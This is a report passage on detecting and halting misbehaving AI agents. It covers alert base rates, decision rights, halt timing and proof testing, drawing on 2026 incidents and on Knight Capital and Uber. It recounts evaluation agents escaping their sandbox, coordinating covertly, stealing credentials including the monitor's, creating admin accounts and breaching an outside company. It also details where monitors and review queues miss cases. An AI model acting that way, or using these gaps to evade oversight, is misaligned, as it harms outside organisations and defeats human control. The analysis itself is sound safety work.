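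Late on 4 July Artifactory failed under the load of the agents' activity. An investigation the next day found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, and responders took it offline within hours. This was the first recorded decision to take anything away from the agents, eight days after the June alert. The outage may have made the decision easier, because stopping a service that was already down interrupted no one's work.

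A rebuilt Artifactory was running about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident. They had removed the shared credentials from new workloads and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. The breach of Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not begin stopping the evaluation until 19 July, after another alert.

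The restart may have mattered more than the advice of 27 June. The agents got out in July through a different vulnerability that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so halting them in June, then making the same repairs and restarting them the same way, might well have led to the same breach. A longer pause would have helped if people had used it to ask why agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response didn't know about the message board on 5 and 6 July, or didn't grasp its importance. Responders had linked the June alert to the message board more than a week earlier, but this link, the most useful part of the finding, was lost somewhere between the on-call staff and those leaders.

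An auditor can look for this kind of loss by comparing what the first investigator wrote with what the person who approved the restart had read. Comparing the two documents takes perhaps an hour.

### The Target breach of 2013

Companies had the same problem with ordinary security software long before they ran AI agents. In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from Target, a US retailer. Staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee reconstructed the case, partly from press reports, in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).

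Target's malware detection system raised urgent alerts when the attackers installed the programs that would carry the card data out of the network, but the security team didn't react. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target hadn't allowed it to, so in practice it was in record-only mode. Target removed the malware in mid-December, after the US Department of Justice contacted the company about the theft.

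Leaving the deletion decision to a person is reasonable, since software that deletes files on its own can break a checkout system during the busiest weeks of the year. But the control then can't work unless that person acts. The Senate staff's account leaves some doubt about what the analysts thought when they saw the alerts, so it is better evidence that the link failed than of why it failed.

### Anthropic's incidents, which raised no alert

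Anthropic's models also got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, but the delay there had a different cause. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic found some transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents.

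The earliest of those three dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The fourth, from January, wasn't found until August. Nobody was watching these evaluations in real time, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first hadn't detected anything either.

People at OpenAI had alerts and let the work continue. At Anthropic, the first link failed, so there was nothing to decide until somebody went looking. Once staff saw suspicious transcripts, they stopped everything in less than a day, before they had confirmed a single incident. This doesn't show that Anthropic has the better decision process, because it is much easier to order a halt during a review that starts two days after a competitor's public disaster than in response to a lone alert on a Saturday in June, like OpenAI's.

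A follow-up letter from US Representative Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that such an incident could happen. If anyone had, the third link failed as well.

### Why responders let flagged work continue

Most alerts about rare events are false, even when the monitor is good. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 0.5% of the harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9 harmful sessions and about 500 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alerts are real.

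In general, if h is the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(harmful | flagged) = h·d / (h·d + (1 − h)·f)

With h = 0.0001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.005, only 1.8% of alerts are real. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 98% of the time. Even a careful reviewer has about a 41% chance of seeing no real alerts in a run of 50. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the day's alerts take 85 hours, which is full-time work for eleven people.

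A more sensitive detector would hardly change this, since even with perfect detection only 10 of 510 alerts would be real. The false-alarm rate matters far more. Cutting it from 0.5% to 0.05% would make about 9 of 59 alerts real, or 15%. This is why companies put filters between the monitor and the reviewers. A second filter that removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real alerts would leave 33 alerts a day, of which 8 are real. Reviewers could then take each one seriously, but the share of harmful sessions that reach them would fall from 90% to 81%.

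The calculation explains why responders lose interest in alerts, but it doesn't explain 27 June very well, because responders investigated that alert and the behaviour it described was really happening. More likely, scanning a network looked like part of the exercise, since agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to behave like attackers. Responders may also have felt they had solved the problem once they knew which evaluation the activity came from, although they had only identified who needed to deal with it.

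Letting a run continue is also the easy choice for the responder on call, because in most cases nothing bad will happen. If the responder stops it, the researchers who own it lose work that day and know whom to blame. Responders will hear about every needless halt but seldom about one that was needed.

### Who may order a halt

A responder's judgement matters only if the responder can act on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 work on running such agents, treats the power to make a given decision, often called a decision right, as part of the system's design. According to this work, the named owner of an escalated case must be able to reject the agent's work, ask for evidence, narrow the task, or authorise the agent to resume. An owner without these powers is accountable for the case but cannot control it.

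The same work recommends that an escalation message include the outcome at stake, a question the reader can answer in one line, the options with a recommendation, and the reason the system can't decide by itself. For the June alert, such a message might have read: "Agents in this evaluation are exchanging messages through a service they share. Pause the evaluation until we know why? Recommended: yes." A reader would have found it much harder to answer "not required" to this message than to a notice about network scanning.

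If the agent keeps working while the question is pending, other work may come to depend on the action before a refusal arrives. The company therefore has to decide in advance what the agent may do in the meantime.

OpenAI says its on-call staff "advised" stopping the evaluation on 27 June, which leaves it unclear whether they could have stopped it themselves or only recommended this to the team that ran it. After the incident, OpenAI planned to clarify who decides on pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, telling affected outsiders, and approving a restart. Including restarts was sensible, given what happened after 7 July. By planning to clarify these decision rights, OpenAI also admitted that they had not been clear enough.

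An auditor can test decision rights by asking the person on call that night how they would stop a particular run, then checking the answer against their account's permissions. The person may need approval from a manager who is asleep, may lack access to the run's cluster, or may believe that only the research team is allowed to stop it. An auditor who reads only the written policy will find, at most, the approval requirement. The auditor can also ask who has the power to overrule a halt. This matters because an on-call engineer who has seen a director restart a halted run within ten minutes will probably not stop the next one.

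Long review times may push developers to let AI agents end jobs or withdraw access directly, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI companies hand work over to agents. The researchers, from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, want companies to report separately on flags that agents resolved without human review. That seems right, since the average response time across all flags could fall while people review fewer cases.

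### How many flags people see

The published figures suggest that people at the leading companies see very few flags. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that less than 0.1% of traffic from the coding agents its own staff use was unmonitored. Pistillo and colleagues add that the monitor reads a session's whole history, reportedly within 30 minutes of the session's end. They calculate from OpenAI's numbers that between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions went on to human review.

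In the invented company with 100,000 sessions a day, that rate would mean between one and ten escalations a day instead of 509. A small team could read those carefully. But the company has ten harmful sessions a day, so at one escalation a day, at least nine of them would never reach a person. One would expect a low escalation rate both from an excellent monitor watching well-behaved agents and from a filter that discards most harmful sessions, so the rate alone can't distinguish the two.

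The high coverage figure is also weak evidence about monitoring outside the coding agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's monitors that read a model's written reasoning didn't run on the cybersecurity evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

People at Anthropic review an even smaller share of flagged transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues combine figures from two of the company's publications: its offline monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after automatic filtering and AI-written summaries. If the software chose the 50 at random, a flagged transcript of real sabotage would have a 0.05% chance of being read. If it ranked transcripts perfectly, and there were fewer than 50 such transcripts,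 the chance would be 100%. The actual chance depends on the filters, and Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively tested the summarising and human review steps and sometimes changes filters without measuring how many real cases the new version misses.

Anthropic reports that these reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. That is too slow to stop most of what an agent might do.

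Reviewers would also struggle to keep up with a sudden rise in alerts. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 a week (about two, by division). This probably overstates the problem, because reviewers would work faster in an emergency, as the report acknowledges, and many of the flags would have the same cause. A single decision to halt one evaluation could therefore settle hundreds of them. But someone would first have to notice that the flags were related, which is harder when the queue shows them one at a time.

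### What GovAI found in the companies' disclosures

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, examined what companies publish about reviewing their internal agents' transcripts after the agents have acted. Its 2026 paper *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything, as far as its researchers knew, and that outsiders couldn't judge from this material how well either company's review system works overall.

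Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a misbehaving agent might take. Anthropic publishes the share of these that its monitors flag, but not the share that reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard flagged transcripts. Anthropic therefore reports the second link but leaves out the start of the third. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. The objection is strong, because a monitor could pass that test and still miss everything subtle.

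GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of synthetic attacks the monitoring pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report what fraction of those the reviewers then escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble what real attacks would look like, since the second and third figures are informative only if they do.

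The second and third figures would be the most valuable additions. Together they measure how well the filters and the reviewers handle cases where the right answer is known in advance, which real traffic can't provide. There is currently almost no evidence of how reliable human reviewers are. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of them, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

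The recommendations stop at escalation, however. A company could follow all five and still have an on-call team that reads every escalated case and advises that the run need not stop. Pistillo and colleagues go further and propose that companies report three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. But this measures only cases that ended in a remedy. The June alert had none, so capturing it would require a separate count of escalated cases in which nobody stopped anything.

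An outsider with access to a company's systems could collect such a count. Charnock and colleagues propose that independent assessors working inside AI companies examine the escalation queues, the filters, and the logs of past incidents. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring earlier in the year included much of what they propose for checking coverage and accuracy, but METR didn't mention escalation or review in its published account.

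### Pausing unless the flag is false

Since the breach, OpenAI's monitors have fed a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as the violation of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. OpenAI now expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

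On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule stops an evaluation unless someone shows that the flag is wrong. An unsure responder no longer has to justify a halt to the researchers who lose work, which removes one of the strongest reasons for letting an evaluation run.

The new rule's practical effect depends on what counts as a false positive. The June responders could have called that alert a false positive because the reported behaviour was what they would expect from a hacking evaluation. The rule would have required them to pause if "false" means only that the reported behaviour didn't happen, but it would have permitted the same decision if "false" also covers behaviour that happened and seemed acceptable. An auditor should ask for the written definition, then read a few closed alerts to see which meaning people use.

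The two 30-minute periods also run one after the other, so an agent can keep working for about an hour after the monitor flags its activity without anyone breaking the rule. Any delay in detection adds to that hour. If nobody answers the page, the agent may not be paused at all. When OpenAI published its report in August, it was still building the software that would automatically end an evaluation in that case.

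The cost of the rule is interrupted work. Let p be the probability that a flagged session is harmful, H the cost of the harm that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing a harmless session. Pausing is worthwhile on average when

p·H > (1 − p)·C

With 9 real alerts in 509, the harm has to be at least 56 times as bad as a needless pause. That condition is easy to meet when the pause delays one coding session by an hour and the danger is the loss of a customer database. It is much harder to meet when a single flag would idle a training run on thousands of chips. A company can make the condition easier to meet by reducing C, for instance with pauses that keep the agent's state and affect only one session. It can also raise p by applying the rule only to severe alerts, as OpenAI does with its pages.

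Suppose the invented company applied the rule to all its alerts anyway, and reviewers cleared 90% of the false ones in time. It would pause about 50 harmless sessions a day, or one in 2,000. If each pause lasted two hours, the company would lose 100 session-hours a day, which looks tolerable compared with the eleven reviewers it would need. Not pausing can also cause large losses. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face incident slowed its model development for a time and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

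OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked this. The claim may also overstate the monitor's ability, because people who improve a detector after an incident know exactly what it should have caught. A bigger limitation is that the claim covers only whether staff would be alerted, not how they would respond. The alert of 27 June reached on-call staff two weeks before the breach, and a day's warning would have been no more useful if they had given the same advice. Under the new rule, a day would be plenty of time, provided that people follow it.

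A later incident, which OpenAI disclosed in September, gives a first idea of whether they do. An agent in a training run got around a network restriction. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it only three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after the review began. Unless someone had paused it in the meantime, this was about two hours longer than the rule allows. The published times don't show how much of the delay was spent deciding to stop the run and how much carrying out that decision.

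## How fast and how completely a halt takes effect

After someone decides to stop an agent, the halt takes time and may miss some of what the agent has started. Both problems affect the fourth link of the chain, the probability that a stop comes before the harm.

### The timing condition

A halt prevents a particular harm only if

T(detect) + T(decide) + T(stop) < T(harm)

T(detect) is the time from when the agent starts on the harmful course until the monitor raises a flag. T(decide) is the further time until a person or program orders a stop, and T(stop) is the time from that order until neither the agent nor anything it started can act. T(harm) is how long the agent needs to do the damage, counted from the same starting point as T(detect). In the invented case of the deleted customer records, the damage took four seconds and detection took two, which left two seconds to order the stop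 and complete it, too little time for any person.

Companies usually report response times measured from the alert, because that's the first event with a time stamp. This leaves out the detection time, T(detect), which is sometimes the longest part of the total delay.

Average response times can also mislead. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to do some damage, the monitor takes 2 minutes and the halt takes 3. Staff decide in 4 minutes during the 70% of hours when someone is at a desk, and in 24 minutes otherwise. The average decision takes 10 minutes, so the average total is 15 minutes, which looks safe. But for 30% of the hours the total is 29 minutes, so the value of the fourth link is about 0.7.

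When harm builds up gradually, a halt that comes too late to prevent all of it can still prevent most of it. In these cases, an auditor should ask how much damage each extra minute of delay allows.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July 2026, OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity connected with the package service that agents had misused before. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later.

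The agents gained extensive access between the alert and the response. According to OpenAI's timeline, by 14:43 they had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Shortly before 16:00 they had full control of a server outside their test environment, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the result as administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began, an agent captured the answer to its assigned task.

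For the stored secrets, the time from alert to harm was at most 2 hours and 40 minutes. Under the 30-minute rule OpenAI has since adopted, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 13:00 unless they could show the alert was false. That would have left more than an hour and a half to carry out the halt.

OpenAI doesn't break down the 5 hours and 34 minutes. According to its timeline, staff only later connected the alert with the ExploitGym evaluation, so they may have spent much of that time finding out which runs to stop. If so, a faster kill command wouldn't have saved much time, but labels linking each account to the run that used it might have. The hour may also have slowed the response, since it was five o'clock on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based.

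The same response started too late to protect Hugging Face. The agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and obtained the first internal data from Hugging Face's servers a little over three days later. The alert that led to a halt came eleven and a half days after they regained access. If it had come on 8 or 9 July, even a response that took five and a half hours would have halted the agents before they obtained any internal data.

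### What a complete halt has to reach

When the harness stops running the model, the agent makes no new tool calls, but much of what it has already started can continue.

| What can outlast the agent | What ends it | What OpenAI did in July |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents and programs it started | Ending every process that belongs to the run | Terminated six groups of containers that the models had created |
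| Queued jobs | Emptying the queue and refusing new launches | Blocked ExploitGym from starting at all |
| Live credentials | Revoking them at the service that issued them | Removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created |
| Changes already made | Reversing them or rebuilding from a clean copy | Rebuilt the cluster, its database and its storage |
| Other running copies of the model | Stopping each copy and locking the stored model | Shut down copies in stages until 29 July |

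Credentials are easy to overlook because they have no visible effect until someone uses them. The administrator account from 16:48 remained until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after responders had begun stopping runs. Also on 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain the administrator access that earlier runs had obtained.

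A company therefore has to revoke every credential the agent could have read, as well as the ones it was given. Some access tokens stay valid until they expire, even if the company closes the account behind them. On 9 July, agents had obtained tokens that were valid for a year. An auditor can compare the time of the halt with the revocation times in the issuing service's own log.

The halt in the last row of the table took longest. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the evaluation. By 23 July it had reports that every workload using this family of research models had shut down, and it locked the weights, the stored numbers that make up a model. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a model to get output) related to the main research model and models derived from it. It then found one more checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training, and shut that down on 29 July, six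 days after the family had reportedly shut down and ten days after the alert.

OpenAI describes the checkpoint as having low traffic and doesn't report that it did any harm. Low traffic probably explains why people missed it, since a search for running models by activity finds the busy ones first. Starting from the list of stored checkpoints and checking which machines have each one loaded would be better. The reports of 23 July may have been honest and careful, but an inventory is stronger evidence than a report that everything has stopped.

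A broader halt avoids some of this searching, because responders can stop every run with a dangerous capability without first working out which ones were involved. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then cleared workloads one at a time. A halt this broad also stops harmless research.

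### The shutdown tools OpenAI is building

OpenAI says it is developing tools to find and halt evaluations company-wide by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. On 19 July, such a tool might have let responders stop all ExploitGym runs as soon as they suspected that evaluation. But it can find only correctly labelled runs, so every run needs its labels from the start and every sub-agent has to inherit them.

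OpenAI plans to shut systems down automatically when a page goes unanswered. This would put an upper limit on T(decide), which currently has no limit when nobody responds. Staff could then miss a page without delaying the halt by five hours. The automatic shutdown wouldn't have helped with the 27 June alert, because staff answered it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a long-term aim of graded responses, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Autonomous shutdown would reduce T(decide) to almost nothing, but the monitor's false-alarm rate would matter far more because nobody would check a flag before work stopped.

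Shutdown tools also need protection from the agents they are meant to stop. On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials from the security monitoring tool. A shutdown tool with credentials in the same store would have been exposed too. Anderson's condition that a program must be unable to tamper with its monitor also applies to the means of halting the program. A company can meet this condition by keeping the shutdown controls in a separate account that no agent environment can reach.

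### Emergency braking in Uber's test car

Software that controls physical machines has had to meet the timing condition for much longer. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then kept changing its classification of her among a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements. It didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

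A feature called action suppression then held back the brakes for one second. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, either the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over. But the software did not alert her when the delay began. It alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when she took the wheel.

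When that one second began, the car was probably already too close to stop before the fatal collision. The software limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car needed about 40 metres to stop within those limits, so the software had to recognise the danger about two seconds before impact. It did so nearly a second too late. Braking at once could still have made the collision less severe, but the software was designed to apply full braking only if that would avoid a collision altogether. Uber changed this after the crash.

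The gap between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds also shows why T(detect) needs a careful definition. The car had data about the pedestrian more than four seconds before it recognised an emergency. An agent's monitor may likewise log the first suspicious action long before it raises a flag. A company that treats the log entry as the moment of detection will then report a much shorter detection time than one that uses the flag.

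The car's second means of stopping was Volvo's automatic braking system. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that it was disabled because its radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. With that system off and Uber's brakes suppressed, the only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking down for most of the last six seconds.

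Delays to filter out false alarms are reasonable, and agent monitors can have them too, but it matters what the agent can do during the delay. Claude Code's auto mode blocks each denied action even before it stops the model, whereas Uber's car kept moving at over 40 miles per hour. Most software can hold a tool call for a second or a minute, but a moving car can't pause like that.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

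On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it could not quickly stop its own software. The US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying most of the findings.

A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges, but missed the eighth. Old code on that server kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been filled, turning 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, Knight bought or sold more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Its loss averaged roughly $10 million for each minute the software ran.

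Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the order system and described an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. According to the SEC, a procedure that included them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the loss.

After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large and growing position on the firm's main risk monitor. The monitor recorded trades only after they happened and wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. It also didn't display account limits or raise an alert when one was exceeded, and its figures fell behind under heavy trading. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automated control stopped orders when the account exceeded it. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because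 another part of the firm had one for some of its strategies.

Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so trying to repair it was a natural choice, but it cost Knight much more than disconnecting it would have. An agent's operators make the same choice when they investigate a flagged run without pausing it.

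### What trading rules require

The US rule that Knight broke, SEC Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and applies to brokers and dealers with market access. It requires controls that stop orders from entering the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if their price, size or duplication suggests a mistake. This report calls such pre-trade controls blocks. A risk monitor like Knight's, which shows trades after they happen, doesn't satisfy the rule however closely people watch it.

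The position of a control matters in trading just as it does for agents. Knight had checks at several earlier points in its software but lacked adequate ones at the router, the last point before the market. Firms must also review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. Knight's review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

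The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, also require pre-trade limits, as well as a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the positions in the overloaded account had come from, because the account held trades from several sources.

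A kill function of this kind acts on orders still waiting, much like an agent's queued jobs, but it can't undo completed trades. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. Its loss came from getting out of those positions.

Companies that run agents could copy the requirement for a kill function fairly directly. The pre-trade limits are harder to copy, because a broker can express much of its risk in dollars and all its orders leave through known connections to an exchange, while an agent's dangerous action may be a short command sent through a route nobody listed. But some actions, such as payments and bulk deletions, have natural numerical limits, which software can enforce without assessing the agent's intent.

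### When stopping does harm

A halt can leave work in a worse state than either finishing it or never starting it. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database in batches, copying each batch and then deleting the originals. If someone halts the agent between batches, every record exists in exactly one place. If the halt comes after a copy but before the deletion, some customers have two records, and a change of address may reach only one of them. If the agent has already pointed the website at the new database, customers whose records haven't been moved will seem not to exist.

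Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model may mistakenly stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT and Codex users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but for developers who use the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. Those developers have to plan for halts they didn't order. OpenAI also can't end programs that the agent has started on the developer's own machines, so the developer's harness has to end them.

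The solution is to define a safe stopping state before the task begins. In that state, nothing the agent started can continue to act, each record or file is complete and in a known place, and the services that depend on it still work. A written log records how far the work has got, so that someone else can resume or reverse it.

Uber's car had a fallback like this for planned handovers. When it approached the end of its mapped area, it warned the operator, and if she didn't take over, it warned her again and slowed down gradually. It had no equally good fallback for emergencies.

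If the company waits for the next safe point before it halts an agent, the wait becomes part of T(stop). Let g be the longest gap between safe points and k the time needed to end the run once it reaches one. The timing condition then limits how far apart they can be:

g < T(harm) − T(detect) − T(decide) − k

Suppose an action would cause harm in 20 minutes. If detection takes 2 minutes, the decision takes 5 and ending the run takes 1, 12 minutes remain, so the points where the run can safely stop must be less than 12 minutes apart. A migration that works in half-hour batches exceeds that limit and needs smaller batches.

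It is often easier to redesign the task so that the agent can be halted safely at almost any moment. In the example, the agent could first copy all the records and leave the originals alone. A person would check the copy and switch the website over to it before allowing the originals to be deleted. For smaller steps, a database transaction gives similar protection by applying a group of changes either completely or not at all. These are ordinary precautions against power cuts and crashes, so a team that already takes them can halt an agent with little extra work.

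Freezing a run in place is risky because the frozen process may hold a database lock that keeps other programs from changing the same records. The company then has to decide how long a freeze may last and who clears the lock.

Some halts can't wait for a safe point. If a monitor flags an agent for clumsy edits, the company might let it finish the current batch. If the agent has left its permitted environment or is deleting the wrong records, it's usually better to stop it at once and repair the half-finished work later. The agent shouldn't do its own cleanup then, because its actions are what's in doubt. A separate program that engineers have written and reviewed beforehand can close the transaction and revoke the credentials.

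OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. This should reduce the number of halts a company needs, since agents in the July evaluations rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve. But a company can't rely on this training to halt an agent, because a halt has to work even when the agent would have carried on.

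## Proof testing: triggering the monitor on purpose and checking that the action stops

A company may run agents for months without needing to halt one. An update during that time can break the connection between the monitor and the halt, and the agents' ordinary work won't show the fault. Chemical plants have the same problem with emergency valves, which may stand open for years before anyone needs them to close. Their engineers run proof tests at planned intervals to find such faults.

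### Hidden faults in safety equipment

*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) divides a plant's protective function into three parts. Input elements, such as a pressure sensor, measure what is happening. A logic solver decides whether to act, and final elements, such as a shutdown valve, carry out the action. The international standard IEC 61508 covers the development of products for these functions, and IEC 61511 covers their use in the process industry. An agent's monitoring system has similar parts. The monitor reads the tool call, a program or a person decides what to do about the flag, and the harness refuses the call or ends the run.

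If a pressure sensor in a chemical plant wrongly reports high pressure, people notice at once because the safety valve closes and production stops. But if the valve has rusted open, nobody notices until the pressure really rises. The same is true of an AI agent's monitor. An engineer whose harmless command is blocked will complain within minutes, but a missing block can go unnoticed until an agent does something that should have been stopped. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, warns that the probability of such a hidden fault keeps growing until something reveals it and somebody repairs it.

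IEC 61511, as quoted in Green and Bell's *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (2017), defines a proof test as a "periodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures" so that a repair can restore the system to new condition, or close to it. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* distinguishes this from a diagnostic test, which equipment runs on itself automatically. A health check that tests every minute whether the monitor's process is running is a diagnostic test. It's worth having, but it also passes when the monitor is in record-only mode.

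### How often a hidden fault is present

Write λ for the rate at which hidden faults arise and T for the time between proof tests. Assume that each test finds every fault and that engineers repair it immediately. At a time t after a test, the probability that a fault is present is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt stays below about 0.1. The probability therefore climbs in a nearly straight line, from 0 just after one test to λT just before the next, and its average is half the final value:

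PFDavg ≈ λT/2

PFDavg, the average probability of failure on demand, is the chance that the function fails if it is needed at a random moment. The formula applies to a single channel with no backup device. Green and Bell work through a system with 1.6 hidden faults per million hours. Testing the same equipment every ten years instead of every year raises its PFDavg from 0.007 to 0.07.

For an agent example, take a monitor whose connection to the block develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.05 a month, or one every 20 months on average. With full monthly tests, λT/2 is 0.025, so the block would fail on about one occasion in 40. For yearly tests, λT is 0.6, which is too large for the straight-line approximation. The exact average is

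1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

which gives about 0.25 (the simple formula would give 0.30). With yearly tests, then, the block would fail on one occasion in four.

This failure probability lowers the share of harmful actions that the four-link chain stops, which was about 41% in the earlier example. If the company had measured the values for the four links while everything was connected, the system would stop about 40% of harmful actions with monthly tests and about 31% with yearly tests.

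The calculation matters most for functions that people rarely use. Ordinary work tests a gate that refuses something every day, although somebody still has to notice if the refusals stop. A command that halts every agent in the company may go unused for a year, so without a deliberate test nobody has recent evidence that it works.

The rate of 0.05 is invented, as nobody appears to have published real fault rates for agent monitors. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how people validate agents, reports that most papers on monitoring propose a local safeguard without linking requirements, simulation and evidence from running systems. A company could estimate its own rate as industry does, by dividing the number of faults by the total operating time. In Green and Bell's example, 750 devices had 14 dangerous failures over ten years. If a company tested 20 monitors every month for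 two years and found 24 hidden faults, its rate would be 24 faults over 480 monitor-months, or 0.05 a month. But the 750 devices were alike and worked under the same conditions, whereas an agent's monitor may have little in common with the one the company first tested after two years of updates.

A constant failure rate may also be the wrong assumption here. Green and Bell's formula is for hardware that fails at random, whereas most software faults probably arrive with a change. With ten changes a month, each with a 0.5% chance of breaking the connection, the average rate would be 0.05 faults a month, but the faults would all start on days when changes were made. This doesn't affect the average much, but it does affect when to test.

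### Tests that reveal only some of the faults

Many tests can find only part of what might be wrong. Engineers call the share of hidden faults that a test reveals its proof test coverage, which has nothing to do with a monitor's coverage of an agent's actions. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, split the hidden faults into those the frequent test can reveal and those that remain until a full overhaul. With c for the share the frequent test reveals, T₁ for the time between frequent tests and T₂ for the time between full ones, the average becomes

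PFDavg ≈ c·λT₁/2 + (1 − c)·λT₂/2

Suppose the monthly test in the agent example reveals 70% of the faults, and the company runs a full test once a year. The first term is 0.0175 and the second is 0.09, so the result is roughly 0.1, about four times the figure for full monthly tests. Most of it comes from the 30% of faults that the monthly test misses.

| Test plan | PFDavg |
|---|---|
| Full test every month | 0.025 |
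| Full test every year | 0.25 |
| 70% test every month, full test every year | 0.10 |
| 70% test every week, full test every year | 0.09 |
| 70% test every month, full test every three months | 0.04 |

The partial test is usually the one that's easy to automate, but running it every week instead of every month hardly reduces the figure. Running the full test every three months cuts it by more than half.

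Valve Magazine (2017) gives 70% as the typical effectiveness of a test that only confirms that a valve can move through its full range. The figure may be much lower if the valve also has to shut tightly, because a valve can close completely and still leak. Similarly, a test may confirm that the harness stopped the model but miss that a program the agent started is still running.

### The switch at Buncefield

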